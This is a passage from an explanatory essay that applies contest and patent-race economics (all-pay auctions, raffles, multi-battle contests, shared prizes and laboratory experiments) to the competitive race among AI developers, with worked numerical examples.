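This reversal requires fairly special conditions. Gale and Stegeman (1994), in *Exclusion in All-Pay Auctions*, showed that it depends on the highest bidder always winning. A politician who could set a different rule would keep the strongest bidder and require it to outbid the others by a fixed margin. With the valuations above, a margin of almost 35 would raise the expected total to about 45.5. That option matters less for AI because nobody designs the contest to collect the companies' money. More relevant to AI, *On the “Exclusion Principle” in all-pay auctions with incomplete information*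 finds that excluding the strongest bidder doesn't raise the total in the simplest contest with private valuations. In Fehr and Schmid's laboratory, exclusion lowered the total even when valuations were known, because the strongest bidders spent far more than the theory predicts.

### Full dissipation without randomizing

In *Search Contests*, rivals together spend the whole prize by following a fixed rule, which seems more realistic for a company than choosing its research budget at random. Each player pays for an attempt at making something, sees how good the result is, and either submits it or tries again. Players can't see each other's results, and the best submission wins a fixed prize.

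Suppose two laboratories compete for a prize of 100 and each attempt costs 1. In equilibrium, each keeps trying until it gets a result in the top 2% of what an attempt can produce. That takes 50 attempts on average, so each laboratory expects to spend 50 and the two together expect to spend 100. Each attempt has a 2% chance of producing a result that good, which then has an even chance of winning the prize, so an attempt is worth 1 on average, the same as its cost.

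The reason is similar to the one in the all-pay auction. A result that only just meets a laboratory's standard is worthless, because a rival will submit something better. The laboratory sets its standard where stopping and trying again have the same expected profit, so trying again must also have an expected profit of zero. With N laboratories, a prize of W and a cost of c per attempt, each laboratory holds out for a result in the top fraction Nc/W of possible results. If more laboratories enter, each one lowers its standard and makes fewer attempts, and expected total spending stays at W. This holds however much better outstanding results are than ordinary ones.

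The result holds only if the players are identical, the prize is fixed, players can make as many attempts as they like, and one attempt by every player would cost less than W in total. If each of the two laboratories could make at most 50 attempts, each would make about 28 on average, and together they would spend about 55. Some profit remains because a laboratory sometimes runs out of attempts before it meets its standard, which may let its rival win easily. A deadline or a fixed supply of chips could limit AI laboratories in this way.

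With three or more players, there are also equilibria in which some hold out for better results than the others and earn a profit. *Search Contests* treats these equilibria as fragile because they break down if those players occasionally submit a worse result by mistake.

### Is the AI race an all-pay auction?

Both researchers and popular writers have applied the all-pay model to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, used an all-pay contest model to study how public policy could keep a race from producing an AGI that endangers humanity. In a widely shared popular argument, the race is an all-pay auction in which a dozen bidders together spend over 90% of the prize's value and bids escalate past what the prize is worth.

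That argument combines three models. The percentage comes from the raffle, in which twelve equal rivals together spend 11/12 of the prize, or 92%. In an all-pay auction, they would spend 100% on average, and two rivals would too. The escalating bids come from a third game, which *The Dollar Auction game* (Shubik, 1971) introduced as a paradox.

In the dollar auction, people bid openly for a dollar. The highest bidder gets it, but the two highest bidders both pay what they bid. Conversable Economist's *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (2011) describes a case where A has bid 95 cents and B has bid a dollar. A loses 95 cents by stopping, but only 5 cents by bidding $1.05 and winning. So A bids again, B faces the same choice, and the bids pass a dollar. In the all-pay auction, rivals choose their outlays once and at the same time, so nobody can raise a bid in response to a rival, and nobody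 spends more than the prize is worth.

Even in the dollar auction, rational bidders together pay no more than a dollar on average in any equilibrium. Ødegaard and Zheng (2017) proved this in *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction*, disproving Shubik's conjecture that they could pay more. In some equilibria, a third bidder keeps overtaking the leading two, and all three keep some profit. Shubik recommended playing the game with a large crowd at a party, "when spirits are high", which suggests that poor calculation contributes a lot to the spectacular results.

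*The Dollar Auction & Economic Bubbles*, an essay that calls AI spending a dollar auction, argues that a company that has already invested billions should keep investing to protect that money, even if its chances of winning are falling. This is a mistake, because the money is gone whether the company continues or not, and falling chances are a reason to stop. Past spending can still be a good reason to continue if it has left the company with chips and staff that make winning cheaper from now on.

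The all-pay auction itself leads to full dissipation only under four conditions, and the AI race seems to meet them only in part.

- **The strongest rivals are equal.** At least two must value the prize equally and get the same results from each dollar. This seems unlikely for AI companies, which differ in their existing businesses, engineers and access to chips. If one of two leading laboratories gets 25% more from each dollar, the total falls to 80% of the prize.
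- **Everyone knows what the prize is worth to each rival.** Wide disagreement among forecasters doesn't by itself break this condition. If every laboratory is equally unsure about the same prize, they compete for its average value and can still spend all of it. Profit survives when each laboratory has private information about what winning would be worth to it.
- **Nothing limits spending.** Rivals must be able to spend up to the full value of the prize. For a prize of $10 trillion, few companies could raise the money, and the supply of chips and power might not be large enough.
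- **The highest spender wins.** This condition is less strict than it sounds. For two rivals, a decisiveness of 2 is enough, and Kirkegaard notes that average outlays can then match those in an all-pay auction even if the rivals are unequal. The rough estimates for AI in the previous section were all below 2, though the highest came close.

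## What changes when the race takes years?

The contests described so far end as soon as the rivals have spent their money. Research takes longer, and spending more on it mainly brings the result sooner. In a patent race, each firm's spending sets its hazard rate, or chance of discovery per unit of time, and the first firm to succeed wins.

### Paying for research up front

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, analysed a race among n identical firms that each spend an amount x once, at the start. That outlay buys a constant hazard rate of h(x). Let a be the rivals' hazard rates added together, i the rate at which firms discount future money, and V the value of the prize on the day of the discovery. A firm's expected profit is then

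V·h(x)/(i + a + h(x)) − x

The firm makes the discovery first with probability h/(a + h), and the wait reduces the prize's present value to (a + h)/(i + a + h) of V. Multiplying these two terms gives the fraction h/(i + a + h).

Each firm's best outlay follows in three steps.

1. One more dollar raises the firm's hazard rate by h′(x), the slope of h. This raises expected winnings by V·h′(x)(a + i)/(i + a + h(x))².
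2. The firm stops where the last dollar brings in exactly a dollar, so V·h′(x)(a + i)/(i + a + h(x))² = 1.
3. Identical firms spend the same amount, so a = (n − 1)h(x).

Suppose V is 100 and each unit of spending adds 1% a year to a firm's hazard rate, so that h equals x when h is measured in percent. With two firms and no discounting, each spends 25, as in the raffle. With a discount rate of 10% a year, the condition becomes 100(x + 10) = (2x + 10)², and each spends about 24.3.

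The race matches the raffle because, if i is zero and h equals x, the fraction in the formula is the firm's share of total spending, which is the rule of a lottery contest. If h equals x raised to the power r, the race is a Tullock contest with decisiveness r. This is a case of the equivalence that Baye and Hoppe found. Chowdhury and Sheremeta (2012) explain in *Strategically Equivalent Contests* that Baye and Hoppe count two games as equivalent only if the expected payoffs are the same, so profits match as well as spending. Discounting works like extra raffle tickets that belong to nobody, and a rate of 10% adds ten.

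The table keeps the 10% discount rate and adds more firms.

| Firms | Each spends | All spend together | All expect in profit | Average wait for the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.3 | 48.5 | 34.4 | 2.1 years |
| 3 | 20.4 | 61.3 | 24.6 | 1.6 years |
| 5 | 14.5 | 72.4 | 15.4 | 1.4 years |
| 10 | 8.1 | 81.1 | 7.9 | 1.2 years |

Each firm spends less as more firms join the race, but the discovery comes earlier because more firms are looking for it. Loury proved that this holds for other hazard functions too, as long as the others cut back only slightly when one firm spends slightly more.

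As the number of firms grows without limit, total spending approaches 90 and profit approaches zero. The other 10 of the prize's value is lost to waiting. When many firms compete in a race that takes years, each can expect almost no profit, even though together they spend less than the prize will be worth when one of them wins it.

### Paying until someone wins

A firm that pays its researchers by the month can stop when a rival makes the discovery. Lee and Wilde (1980), in a reply also called *Market Structure and Innovation*, changed Loury's model in this way. Apart from a fixed starting cost F, each firm now spends x per year until somebody wins, and its expected profit is

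(V·h(x) − x)/(i + a + h(x)) − F

Each firm now spends more per year when it faces more rivals, which reverses one of Loury's main results. A firm that wins today gets the prize but gives up its chance of winning later. More rivals make that later chance worth less, so the firm gains more by winning today. This doesn't raise spending in Loury's model, because a firm has to commit all its money at the start, when each added rival makes that money less likely to pay off.

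Suppose a firm's hazard rate rises with the square root of its yearly spending, so that 4 a year buys a hazard rate of 20% and 16 a year buys 40%. The prize is still 100 and the discount rate 10%, and there is no fixed cost. Each firm spends 12.9 a year when there are two firms and 22.5 a year when there are ten. But the average length of the race falls from about 17 months to two and a half, so the present value of each firm's expected total spending falls from 15.8 to 4.6. In this example, the two models give different results for how fast each firm spends, but in both, more rivals reduce its total spending.

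AI companies' accounts may show annual budgets rising because the race has become more crowded, even if each company expects to spend less in total over the race. A company that has built a data centre is closer to the firm in Loury's model, since it can't recover most of that cost if a rival wins next month, while a company that rents chips and can lay off staff is closer to the one in Lee and Wilde's.

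### Too many laboratories

In the first example, a single owner of all the laboratories would spend 21.6 in total and wait 4.6 years on average, while two rivals spend 48.5. The rivals spend more because a firm that speeds up its research considers its own higher chance of winning but ignores the reduction in its rival's chance. Even if the discovery were worth 100 to society as well as to the winner, the two rivals would be spending too much to get it early.

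Free entry makes the waste worse. If each laboratory has a fixed cost of 5, three enter, because each of three expects a profit of 8.2 before that cost, while each of four would expect only 4.8. After fixed costs, the three expect a combined profit of 9.6, whereas a single laboratory would have earned 41.8. Loury showed that too many firms enter whenever research has increasing returns at first, as it does if a laboratory must pay for equipment before it can discover anything. Each firm also spends too little to get the most speed per dollar. Lee and Wilde found that this underspending depends on firms paying up front, but that the excess entry doesn't.

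Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, compared the number of laboratories, their speed and the risk of project failure they accept with what would be best for society. They found that competition in research raises the level of innovation, possibly too far, and that firms may do their research too fast while accepting too little risk of failure. Rival laboratories can therefore waste money by duplicating each other's work and still neglect a long shot worth trying.

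### When rivals can see each other's progress

In all these models, a firm that has worked for five years without success is no closer to the discovery than one that started yesterday. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) objected in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that such a contest is not really a race, because nobody can pull ahead. In their first model, a firm's hazard rate rises with its experience. Research is profitable for one firm alone, but two firms would both lose money if neither dropped out.

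A firm with any head start then faces no competition. If both firms kept going, the leader would be the first to gain enough experience to make fighting to the end profitable. The follower would still lose money by fighting at that point, so it would have to quit. Both firms can foresee this, so the follower doesn't start. It stays out even if its chance of making the discovery first is almost as good as the leader's, because it can never become the favourite.

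In their third model, a firm that falls behind can sometimes catch up, because each firm learns of its rival's progress one period late. The firms must complete a certain number of steps. Suppose the prize is 100, and in each period a firm can take one step at a cost of 5, take two at a cost of 12, or quit.

- If the firms are level with eight steps to go, both go fast. They finish together after four periods, having spent 48 each, and a coin toss decides the winner. Total spending is 96.
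- If one firm has eight steps to go and the other has ten, the second quits. The leader takes one step at a time, spends 40 and keeps 60.
- If the gap is only one step, the follower sometimes quits and sometimes sprints, and expects no profit either way. The leader varies its speed so that the follower can't be sure of catching up.

A lead of two steps thus cuts total spending from 96 to 40. If the firms are level and further from the finish, they expect no profit. They begin with a burst of research, after which one firm drops out. On average, the burst costs as much as the survivor's later profit.

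A bigger prize makes close rivals compete for longer, but it doesn't draw a rival that is two steps behind back into the race. An announcement that AI is worth far more than anyone thought could therefore raise spending sharply in an even race but hardly at all in a lopsided one.

Harris and Vickers found a similar pattern in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985), where firms take turns to advance. Once one firm is far enough ahead, its rival gives up and the leader can finish at its own pace.

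Followers have more reason to stay in the race if they might overtake the leader in one jump. The second model in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition* requires a preliminary invention before the main one. A firm with less experience may get there first by luck, and the old leader may then quit. Both firms may therefore do research at the first stage, although they would lose money if both continued to the end. Similarly, an AI company that is behind on current methods might stay in the race in the hope of finding the next method first.

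### The rush to move first

Being able to see a rival can also make firms move too early. Suppose either of two firms could launch a new product. A launch costs 140 today, and the cost falls by 20 a year until it reaches 40 in year five. The first to launch gains 100 and the other gets nothing. Ignoring discounting, a firm without a rival would wait until year five and make a profit of 60.

With a rival, waiting that long doesn't work, because the other firm could launch slightly earlier and win the whole prize. Each firm keeps moving its launch date forward until launching first gains it nothing. That happens in year two, when a launch costs 100, the full value of the prize. One firm spends that amount and the other spends nothing.

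Fudenberg and Tirole analysed this kind of rush in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (1985). With two firms, the threat of being overtaken drives the first mover's profit down to the second mover's. If the second firm in the example could still make 20 by following later, the first would launch in year three, at a cost of 80, and also make 20. With more than two firms, profits need not be equal. When there is little to gain from moving first, both firms may wait instead.

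The rush could matter for AI if the cost of training a given model falls quickly, because a company that trains it a year early pays extra for the lead. The winner pays this extra cost, so an estimate that counts only the losing companies' wasted spending would miss it.

### A race made of many battles

Many long contests consist of separate battles, such as the state primaries in an American presidential campaign. Research on them builds on two models that Harris and Vickers published in 1987. In one, a player wins the contest by being the first to win a set number of battles, and in the other, called a tug-of-war, by getting a set number of battles ahead.

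Consider a best-of-three contest for a prize of 100, in which each battle is a raffle between two firms.

1. If each firm has won once, the third battle is an ordinary raffle for the prize. Each spends 25 and expects a profit of 25.
2. After the first battle, the firm that won it is fighting for the difference between 100 and 25, which is 75. The loser is fighting for only 25. By the rule for unequal rivals, the leader spends 14.1, the follower spends 4.7, and the leader wins three times out of four.
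3. Before the first battle, a firm that wins can expect a further profit of 67.2 and one that loses can expect 1.6. Each therefore fights for the difference of 65.6 and spends a quarter of it, 16.4.

A firm that loses the first battle through bad luck cuts its spending from 16.4 to 4.7, and the leader can spend less too. Economists call this the *discouragement effect*. In *Dynamic Contests*, Konrad (2010) identified it as common in races, tugs-of-war, knockout tournaments and repeated fights over who holds the top position. On average, the firms spend 64 in total, which is more than the 50 they would spend on a single raffle, because there are more battles, but much less than the prize.

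Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests*, proved that contests of this kind never fully dissipate the prize. The theorem covers two players who care only about expected profit, value the prize equally and see the result of each battle before fighting the next. The odds in each battle depend on relative spending, with diminishing returns, as in a Tullock contest with r no higher than one. The rules for winning overall can be almost anything, as long as some finite run of results would settle the contest. A tug-of-war qualifies even though it could go on forever, because one side could end it by winning enough battles in a row.

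Luck leaves the players some profit in every battle. If the battles are raffles, the two players' combined expected profit before any battle is at least a quarter of what it will be afterwards, whoever wins. After the last battle, the winner has the whole prize, V. Working backwards along the shortest route, their combined expected profit is therefore at least V/4 before the last battle, at least V/16 before the previous one, and so on. If the contest can't end in fewer than L battles, their combined expected profit at the start is more than V/4ᴸ.

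This guarantee shrinks quickly as the number of victories needed to win rises. In a best-of-three, it is 6.25 out of 100, although the firms actually keep 36. If the winner needs four victories, it is 0.4, so the firms could spend 99.6% of the prize without contradicting the theorem. The guarantee also fails if battles are too decisive. A single all-pay auction between equals uses up the whole prize, as does a single Tullock contest with r at 2. Some plausible values of r for AI are above one, so the theorem's condition may not hold for them.

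Deng and colleagues found that total spending in a tug-of-war stays below a fixed fraction of the prize, even if the lead needed to win grows without limit. The follower gives up long before the leader has formally won. The same holds for any long symmetric contest in which only the number of past wins matters, not their order, because an early win then helps for the rest of the contest.

Spending can come close to the full prize if leads don't last. One example is a contest that a player wins only by winning several battles in a row, so that one defeat wipes out its progress. If each battle is a raffle, expected spending is 68% of the prize when a player needs two wins in a row, compared with 64% in a best-of-three. As the required streak gets longer, spending approaches 100%. Deng and colleagues showed that spending can get close to the full prize only if the advantage changes hands. Each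 player must almost certainly go through a period in which its prospects are nearly worthless, and the contest must still be open afterwards.

They illustrated this with a contest over many rounds between an incumbent and a challenger. In each round, a shock such as a new technology may reopen the contest. The incumbent then has a strong advantage, but over enough rounds it will almost certainly lose its position. Only the firm that is the incumbent at the end gets the prize. The incumbent spends heavily because it has so much to lose, and the challenger stays in because there will be other shocks. If the incumbent's advantage is strong enough and there are many rounds, the two together spend almost as much as the prize is worth.

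### Successive models, public rankings and imitation

Each generation of AI models is something like a battle. How much a laboratory carries over from one generation to the next largely determines whether the contest is more like the tug-of-war or the incumbent's contest. Customers, chips and experienced staff carry over, which should let a leader build up an advantage and discourage the others, but a change of method could make much of that advantage worthless. Mertens and colleagues traced only a small share of performance to lasting differences between developers, which suggests that leads in quality may not last, though a lead in customers or money could last longer.

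These theories mostly put the whole reward at the end of the race. But AI companies also sell the models they build along the way, so a company with little hope of being first to transformative AI can still make money from this year's model. Konrad and Kovenock (2006), in *Multi-battle contests*, studied races in which players can also win prizes for individual battles, which can weaken the discouragement effect. A company that is far behind may therefore keep spending without expecting to overtake the leader.

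Public rankings let laboratories compare their rivals' released models, but not unreleased models or training runs. This resembles the race with delayed information, in which firms can't see their rivals' research from the last period. A company that seems slightly behind might be level or two steps behind, and the theory predicts very different spending in those cases. If governments made laboratories disclose more, the delay would shrink. In the delayed-information model, firms behind the leader would then drop out sooner, which would save money but could leave one laboratory without a serious rival.

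Patent-race models are weakest on imitation, since most of them give the loser nothing. In *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races*, Doraszelski (2008) added a reward for the loser to a two-firm race in which both firms pay costs until one wins. In one numerical example, the winner takes everything and each firm chooses a hazard rate of 16.7% a year, about twice the 8.5% that would maximise their joint profit. In another, the loser can copy the discovery immediately and for free, and each firm chooses 7.3%, below the joint optimum of 12.9%. The firms lose profit in both examples, but in the second they lose it by spending too little, because each would rather wait for the other to pay for the discovery.

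Firms race if copying a successful rival is worth less to them than still being in the race, because the rival's success then hurts them. If copying is worth more, they benefit from the rival's success and wait. AI companies can learn a good deal from a rival's published research and from using its models, but copying takes time, and the leader may have advanced further by then.

Learning from rivals does not always reduce spending. Chowdhury and Sheremeta showed that if each firm in a lottery contest benefits from its rival's spending whether it wins or loses, both firms spend the same amount as they would without that benefit and earn more. Imitation weakens the incentive to race only to the extent that it narrows the gap between the payoffs from winning and losing.

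## What if the winner does not take everything?

In most of the contests so far, one winner took the whole prize, but several companies might share the profit from transformative AI. In an all-pay auction between equal rivals, sharing the prize makes them spend less only if whoever comes last also gets something.

### Prizes for second and third place

Suppose three equal laboratories compete in an all-pay auction with known prizes of 60 for the highest spender, 30 for the next and 10 for the lowest. A laboratory can collect 10 by spending nothing, so none will accept an expected profit below 10. None can expect more than 10 either, for the same reason that equal rivals for a single prize expect no profit. On average, the three laboratories together therefore spend 70 of the 100 in prize money and keep 30 as profit.

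With n equal rivals, prizes that add up to V and a last prize of L,

expected total = V − nL

Barut and Kovenock solved this kind of contest in 1998. Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2023), in *Choosing Your Own Luck*, retrace the argument for the case where the last prize is zero. In that case, the rivals together spend the whole prize fund on average, however it is divided. The general formula follows because rivals compete only for the amount by which each prize exceeds the last one. Subtracting the last prize from every prize therefore doesn't change anyone's incentives, as Baranski and Goel (2024) point out in *The effect of competition in contests*.

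The table compares this with a raffle that has a separate draw for second place, after the winner has removed its tickets.

| Prizes | Total spending in an all-pay auction | Total spending in a raffle |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 0, 0 | 100 | 66.7 |
| 60, 40, 0 | 100 | 46.7 |
| 60, 30, 10 | 70 | 36.7 |
| 40, 30, 30 | 10 | 6.7 |

In the raffle, moving 40 from the winner to the runner-up saves money even though the last laboratory still gets nothing. An extra ticket helps a laboratory much more in the draw for first place than in the draw for second, partly because a laboratory that wins the first draw can't enter the second. *Multiple-Prize Contests* (Sisak, 2009) surveyed the research and found that a first prize always encourages effort, while the effect of later prizes depends on the contest.

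Dividing the prize also makes spending in an all-pay auction less erratic. With a single prize of 100, each laboratory spends less than 25 half the time and more than 60 about 23% of the time. With prizes of 60, 40 and 0, each spends less than 35 half the time and never more than 60.

New entrants can undo the saving from a third prize. If a fourth equal laboratory joins the contest for 60, 30 and 10, whoever comes last gets nothing, and expected spending rises back to 100. Room for three profitable companies in a market therefore reduces their spending only if something keeps a fourth out.

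Losing can also be worse than getting nothing. Suppose two states compete, and the winner gains 100 while the loser suffers a harm worth 50. The gap is 150, so in an all-pay auction they together spend 150 on average, and each expects to end up 50 worse off than if there had been no contest. A state that spends nothing still loses 50, because the other state is then certain to win. Companies can usually leave a market, so they are less likely to face this problem.

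### When one prize draws the most effort

So far we have assumed that the laboratories know each other's abilities and valuations. Moldovanu and Sela (2001) studied contestants who know only their own ability. They found that someone with a fixed prize budget gets the most effort by offering a single prize, as long as the cost of effort rises in proportion to effort or more slowly.

Suppose each of three laboratories could collect only a fraction of a prize's face value. Each knows its own fraction, but its rivals know only that that fraction is equally likely to be anything from zero to one. A single prize of 100 then draws total spending of 50 on average, while prizes of 60 and 40 draw only 30. The second prize gives weaker laboratories more to compete for, but the strongest ones, which do most of the spending, lose less by coming second.

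Baranski and Goel showed that a single prize draws the most effort when there are only a few possible levels of ability, all contestants draw their ability from the same distribution, and costs are proportional to effort. Even a little uncertainty about rivals is enough for this result, which contradicts Sisak's suggestion that several prizes might still be best in such contests. Baranski and Goel also found that moving money between lower prizes, such as from third place to second, can either raise or lower effort, depending on how common able contestants are.

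The answer can change if each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. Fang, Noe and Strack found in *Turning Up the Heat* (2020) that, in this case, making prizes more unequal or adding contestants always reduces effort among equal contestants. AI laboratories may be in this position if their own demand pushes up the price of chips and power.

Less effort doesn't necessarily mean less spending, though. In Kim and colleagues' calculation, the rivals' expected costs still add up to the whole prize fund, whatever the shape of the cost curve. Suppose doubling the amount of research quadruples its cost. Three equal laboratories competing for prizes of 60, 40 and 0 then spend as much as they would for a single prize of 100, but do about 10% more research. With a single prize, each laboratory alternates between very small and very large efforts, and the large ones cost more per unit of research.

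People in a laboratory experiment responded to a second prize more strongly than the theory predicts. Allison, Lepore and Shafran (2016), in *Prize Scarcity and Bidding Behavior in All-Pay Contests with Multiple Prizes*, had students bid in groups of three, either for one prize of 800 tokens or for two prizes of 400. The theory predicts total spending of 800 in both contests, but the total averaged 1,022 for the single prize and 616 for the two smaller ones. Six students competing for two prizes of 800 spent 2,125, when the theory predicts 1,600. Spending seemed to depend on how many people had to lose, not on whether there was a second prize.

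### A prize that grows as rivals spend

Spending on AI can also make the prize bigger, because better models are worth more to customers. Chung (1996) analysed this possibility in *Rent-seeking contest when the prize increases with aggregate efforts*.

Two firms enter a raffle for a prize that starts at $100 and grows by 50 cents for every dollar that either firm spends. The larger prize returns to each firm, on average, 50 cents of every dollar it spends, so the firm behaves as if a dollar cost only 50 cents. Each firm therefore spends $50, instead of the $25 it would spend if the prize were fixed at $100. Total spending is $100, the prize grows to $150, and the firms keep $50 between them, the same as with the fixed prize.

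The dissipation ratio has risen from 0.5 to 0.67, but the firms are no worse off. Someone who compared their spending with the original estimate of 100 would wrongly conclude that they had spent the prize's full value. This could easily happen with AI, because forecasters may have estimated the market's size before companies paid for the research that enlarged it. The opposite mistake is possible too, since each extra dollar will probably add less to the prize as spending rises.

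### Naudé and Dimitri's race for general AI

Naudé and Dimitri built their model of a race for artificial general intelligence around the question of who would take part. Despite its name, their "all-pay contest" is closer to a raffle than to an all-pay auction. If a team spends x and its rivals spend y, then

chance that the team wins = a·x/(b + x + y)

Here a is the highest chance of success that the team's technology allows, and b measures how hard the research is. Since b is above zero, every team may fail. The unusual assumption is that teams maximise their chance of winning, not their profit, and stop only when they would expect to lose money.

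Suppose the prize is 100, b is 10 for both teams, and a is 0.4 for the stronger team and 0.35 for the weaker one. The stronger team spends 30, which gives it a 30% chance of winning and an expected profit of zero. The weaker team would lose money at any level of spending, so it stays out. In general, only the team with the best combination of technology and costs takes part, unless several teams tie for the best. Naudé and Dimitri concluded that there would never be very many serious competitors.

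That conclusion depends heavily on what the teams want. If the stronger team cared about profit instead, it would spend only 4.4, and the weaker team, still trying to maximise its chance of winning, would spend 20.6. The weaker team would then be more likely to win, despite its worse technology. A slightly weaker rival also stays in an ordinary raffle between profit-seeking firms. So the model explains a race with few competitors only if the leader is willing to give up all its expected profit to win. Some founders of AI companies may be willing to do that, but their investors probably aren't.

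Naudé and Dimitri also added an intermediate prize for a team that develops advanced AI but not the dominant system. If the stronger team has up to a 50% chance of ending up with an intermediate result worth 20, it spends 40 instead of 30, and its chance of developing the dominant system rises from 30% to 32%. This consolation prize increases spending, whereas those in the contests above reduced it or left it unchanged, because this one adds to the total prize value and goes only to a team that has paid for research. It therefore makes research less risky without rewarding anyone for staying out.

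They suggested two main ways for governments to influence the race.

- **A tax on the winning system**, with a higher rate the more dangerous the system is. With the numbers above and no intermediate prize, a 50% tax would cut the stronger team's spending from 30 to 10, and a 75% tax would end the race.
- **Public procurement**, in which a government pays for intermediate results and attaches safety conditions. Naudé and Dimitri hoped that this would also help teams cooperate.

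In the model, the tax works as intended if governments can measure danger and companies can't move elsewhere. The case for intermediate prizes is weaker. In the model they make the dominant system more likely, and teams never choose how safe to make it, so any safety benefit has to come entirely from the conditions attached to the money. Naudé and Dimitri acknowledged that an intermediate prize would make public control more urgent. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Races as Innovation Contests*, Naudé, Gries and Dimitri (2024) returned to how governments could steer such a race towards safer AI, and again stressed the teams' goals and the possibility of a second prize.

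### Could a lead become permanent?

Whether transformative AI would have a single winner depends largely on whether a lead tends to grow or shrink. Economies of scale favour the largest company. Training a model costs the same however many people use it, so a $50 billion training run costs $500 per customer for a company with 100 million customers but $5,000 for one with 10 million. This is a reason to expect few companies, but not necessarily only one, since several could each have enough customers to cover that cost.

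The stronger argument is that AI could speed up its own improvement. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the research organisation RAND, models a leading economy and a following one. The model tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have to run it. Copying and investment by the follower tend to close these gaps, but three feedback loops can widen them:

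- Better AI speeds up AI research, so a lead in quality grows by itself.
- Wider use of AI produces data and experience that improve it, and better AI comes into wider use.
- Higher income pays for more hardware, which allows wider use, which improves the AI and raises income again.

A lead can therefore keep growing even if AI never improves itself. Suppose the gaps in quality and use would each shrink at a rate of 20% a year if neither affected the other, but each unit of one gap adds 0.3 units a year to the other. If hardware is plentiful, the lead grows whenever the product of these two effects exceeds the product of the two rates of shrinkage. It does here, since 0.3 × 0.3 is 0.09 and 0.2 × 0.2 is only 0.04.

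Sytsma ran the model thousands of times with different assumptions. In about a fifth of the runs, the lead was the kind that fades. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, and 96% of those runs included AI that speeds up its own improvement.

These shares depend on the ranges from which the model's inputs were drawn, so they aren't probabilities. The rate at which a lead in quality grows or shrinks by itself was drawn from a range of −30% to +50% a year, with every value equally likely. Five-eighths of that range is positive, so in most runs a lead tends to grow by itself. The upper limit is based on an estimate of how much automation could speed up software research. It also depends on two fractions that nobody has measured: the share of software progress that matters for the quality of AI, assumed to be half, and the share of the leader's speed-up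 that survives copying, assumed to be a quarter.

The follower's chances of recovering also depend on what caused the leader's advantage. Sytsma took runs that had been heading for a 100-fold gap and had the follower act once the leader's income was five times its own. Strong restrictions on the leader's technology and hardware prevented the 100-fold gap in 93% of cases without self-improving AI, but in only 12% of cases with it. The report first describes such leads as essentially permanent, but its conclusion allows that they could still be reversed.

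Companies may find it harder than countries to keep a lead. They buy chips from the same suppliers and hire each other's staff, which helps followers catch up. But a company that falls behind, unlike a country, can run out of money and close.

### How long do leads in AI last?

Leads in AI have been short so far. In 2018, Naudé and Dimitri named Amazon, IBM and Google as the companies that dominated American patent applications in machine learning. In late 2026, Google is still among the leaders, but its closest rivals are OpenAI and Anthropic, and Anthropic didn't exist in 2018. Patents are a crude measure of who is ahead, but the change suggests that leading early in research didn't guarantee staying ahead. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind the leading ones.

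A lead of a few months is worth little if the others then catch up permanently. Suppose the leader earns a steady extra profit until that happens and nothing extra afterwards. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a six-month lead is worth about 5% of a permanent one, and a five-year lead about 39%. If the potential profit grows by 5% a year, those figures fall to about 2.5% and 22%, because more of the value lies in later years. But a company that stays six months ahead with every new model would keep earning the extra profit, so the value of a lead depends on how long the same company stays in front.

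Imitation also limits what the leader can charge. If customers can run a free model that is nearly as good, they will pay the leader only for the difference. Much of the value of AI then goes to customers, and the laboratories have a smaller prize to compete for. Falling prices alone don't prove that this is happening, because the cost of running a model of a given quality also falls, so a company can cut its prices without reducing its margin.

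The closeness of today's leading AI developers is weaker evidence against a winner-take-all race than it looks. Nobody has won yet, so the small gaps between them don't show that winning would be worth little, and close rivals spend the most in an all-pay auction. The leaders have also stayed close during a period when people did most of the research. If AI made progress four times as fast, a follower six months behind would lack advances that now take two years to develop.

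Suppose three equal laboratories compete in an all-pay auction for profits of 100, with a 20% chance that the winner takes everything and an 80% chance that they share the profits equally. A laboratory that spends nothing can then expect 26.7, and the three together spend only 20. But this assumes that a laboratory could stop spending and still collect its equal share. In practice, its models would soon be out of date and its customers would leave. If the laboratory that spends least gets nothing in either case, the three together spend the full 100, even though the winner will probably have to share.

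## Do real contestants spend what the theory predicts?

Experimenters have run these contests for real money since the 1980s, and participants usually spend far more than the theory predicts. Outside the lab, spending varies widely. Bitcoin miners probably spend most of what they win, while American companies give politicians a tiny fraction of the government money at stake.

### Raffles in the laboratory

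Millner and Pratt's 1989 experiment was the first on a lottery contest, according to Sheremeta's *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (2013). Pairs of participants competed for a prize of $8 and changed opponents between rounds. In theory, each participant should have spent $2. On average they spent significantly more, and the amounts varied widely between individuals.

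Sheremeta reviewed 30 experiments of this kind. In 28 of them, participants spent significantly more than predicted, by 10% to 256%. The median excess was 72%. At that level, two players together spend 86% of the prize instead of 50%, and four spend 129% instead of 75%. The four players then lose money as a group, as players did in several of the experiments.

The excess tends to grow with the number of players. Lim and colleagues found the following totals, as percentages of the prize.

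| Players | Predicted total | Excess over prediction | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 30% | 65% |
| 4 | 75% | 61% | 121% |
| 9 | 89% | 230% | 293% |

The nine players spent nearly three times the prize, although rational players would never together spend more than it is worth on average.

Practice doesn't reliably stop people from overspending. In one experiment with groups of four, both men and women overspent over 30 rounds. Practice helped more when Chowdhury, Sheremeta and Turocy divided the prize in proportion to spending instead of drawing a winner. The theory predicted the same spending under both rules, but participants came closer to the prediction when they shared the prize, and their choices moved towards it over time. A player who gets a share of the prize can see what an extra token bought, but a player learns very little from winning or losing a draw.

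### All-pay auctions and tournaments

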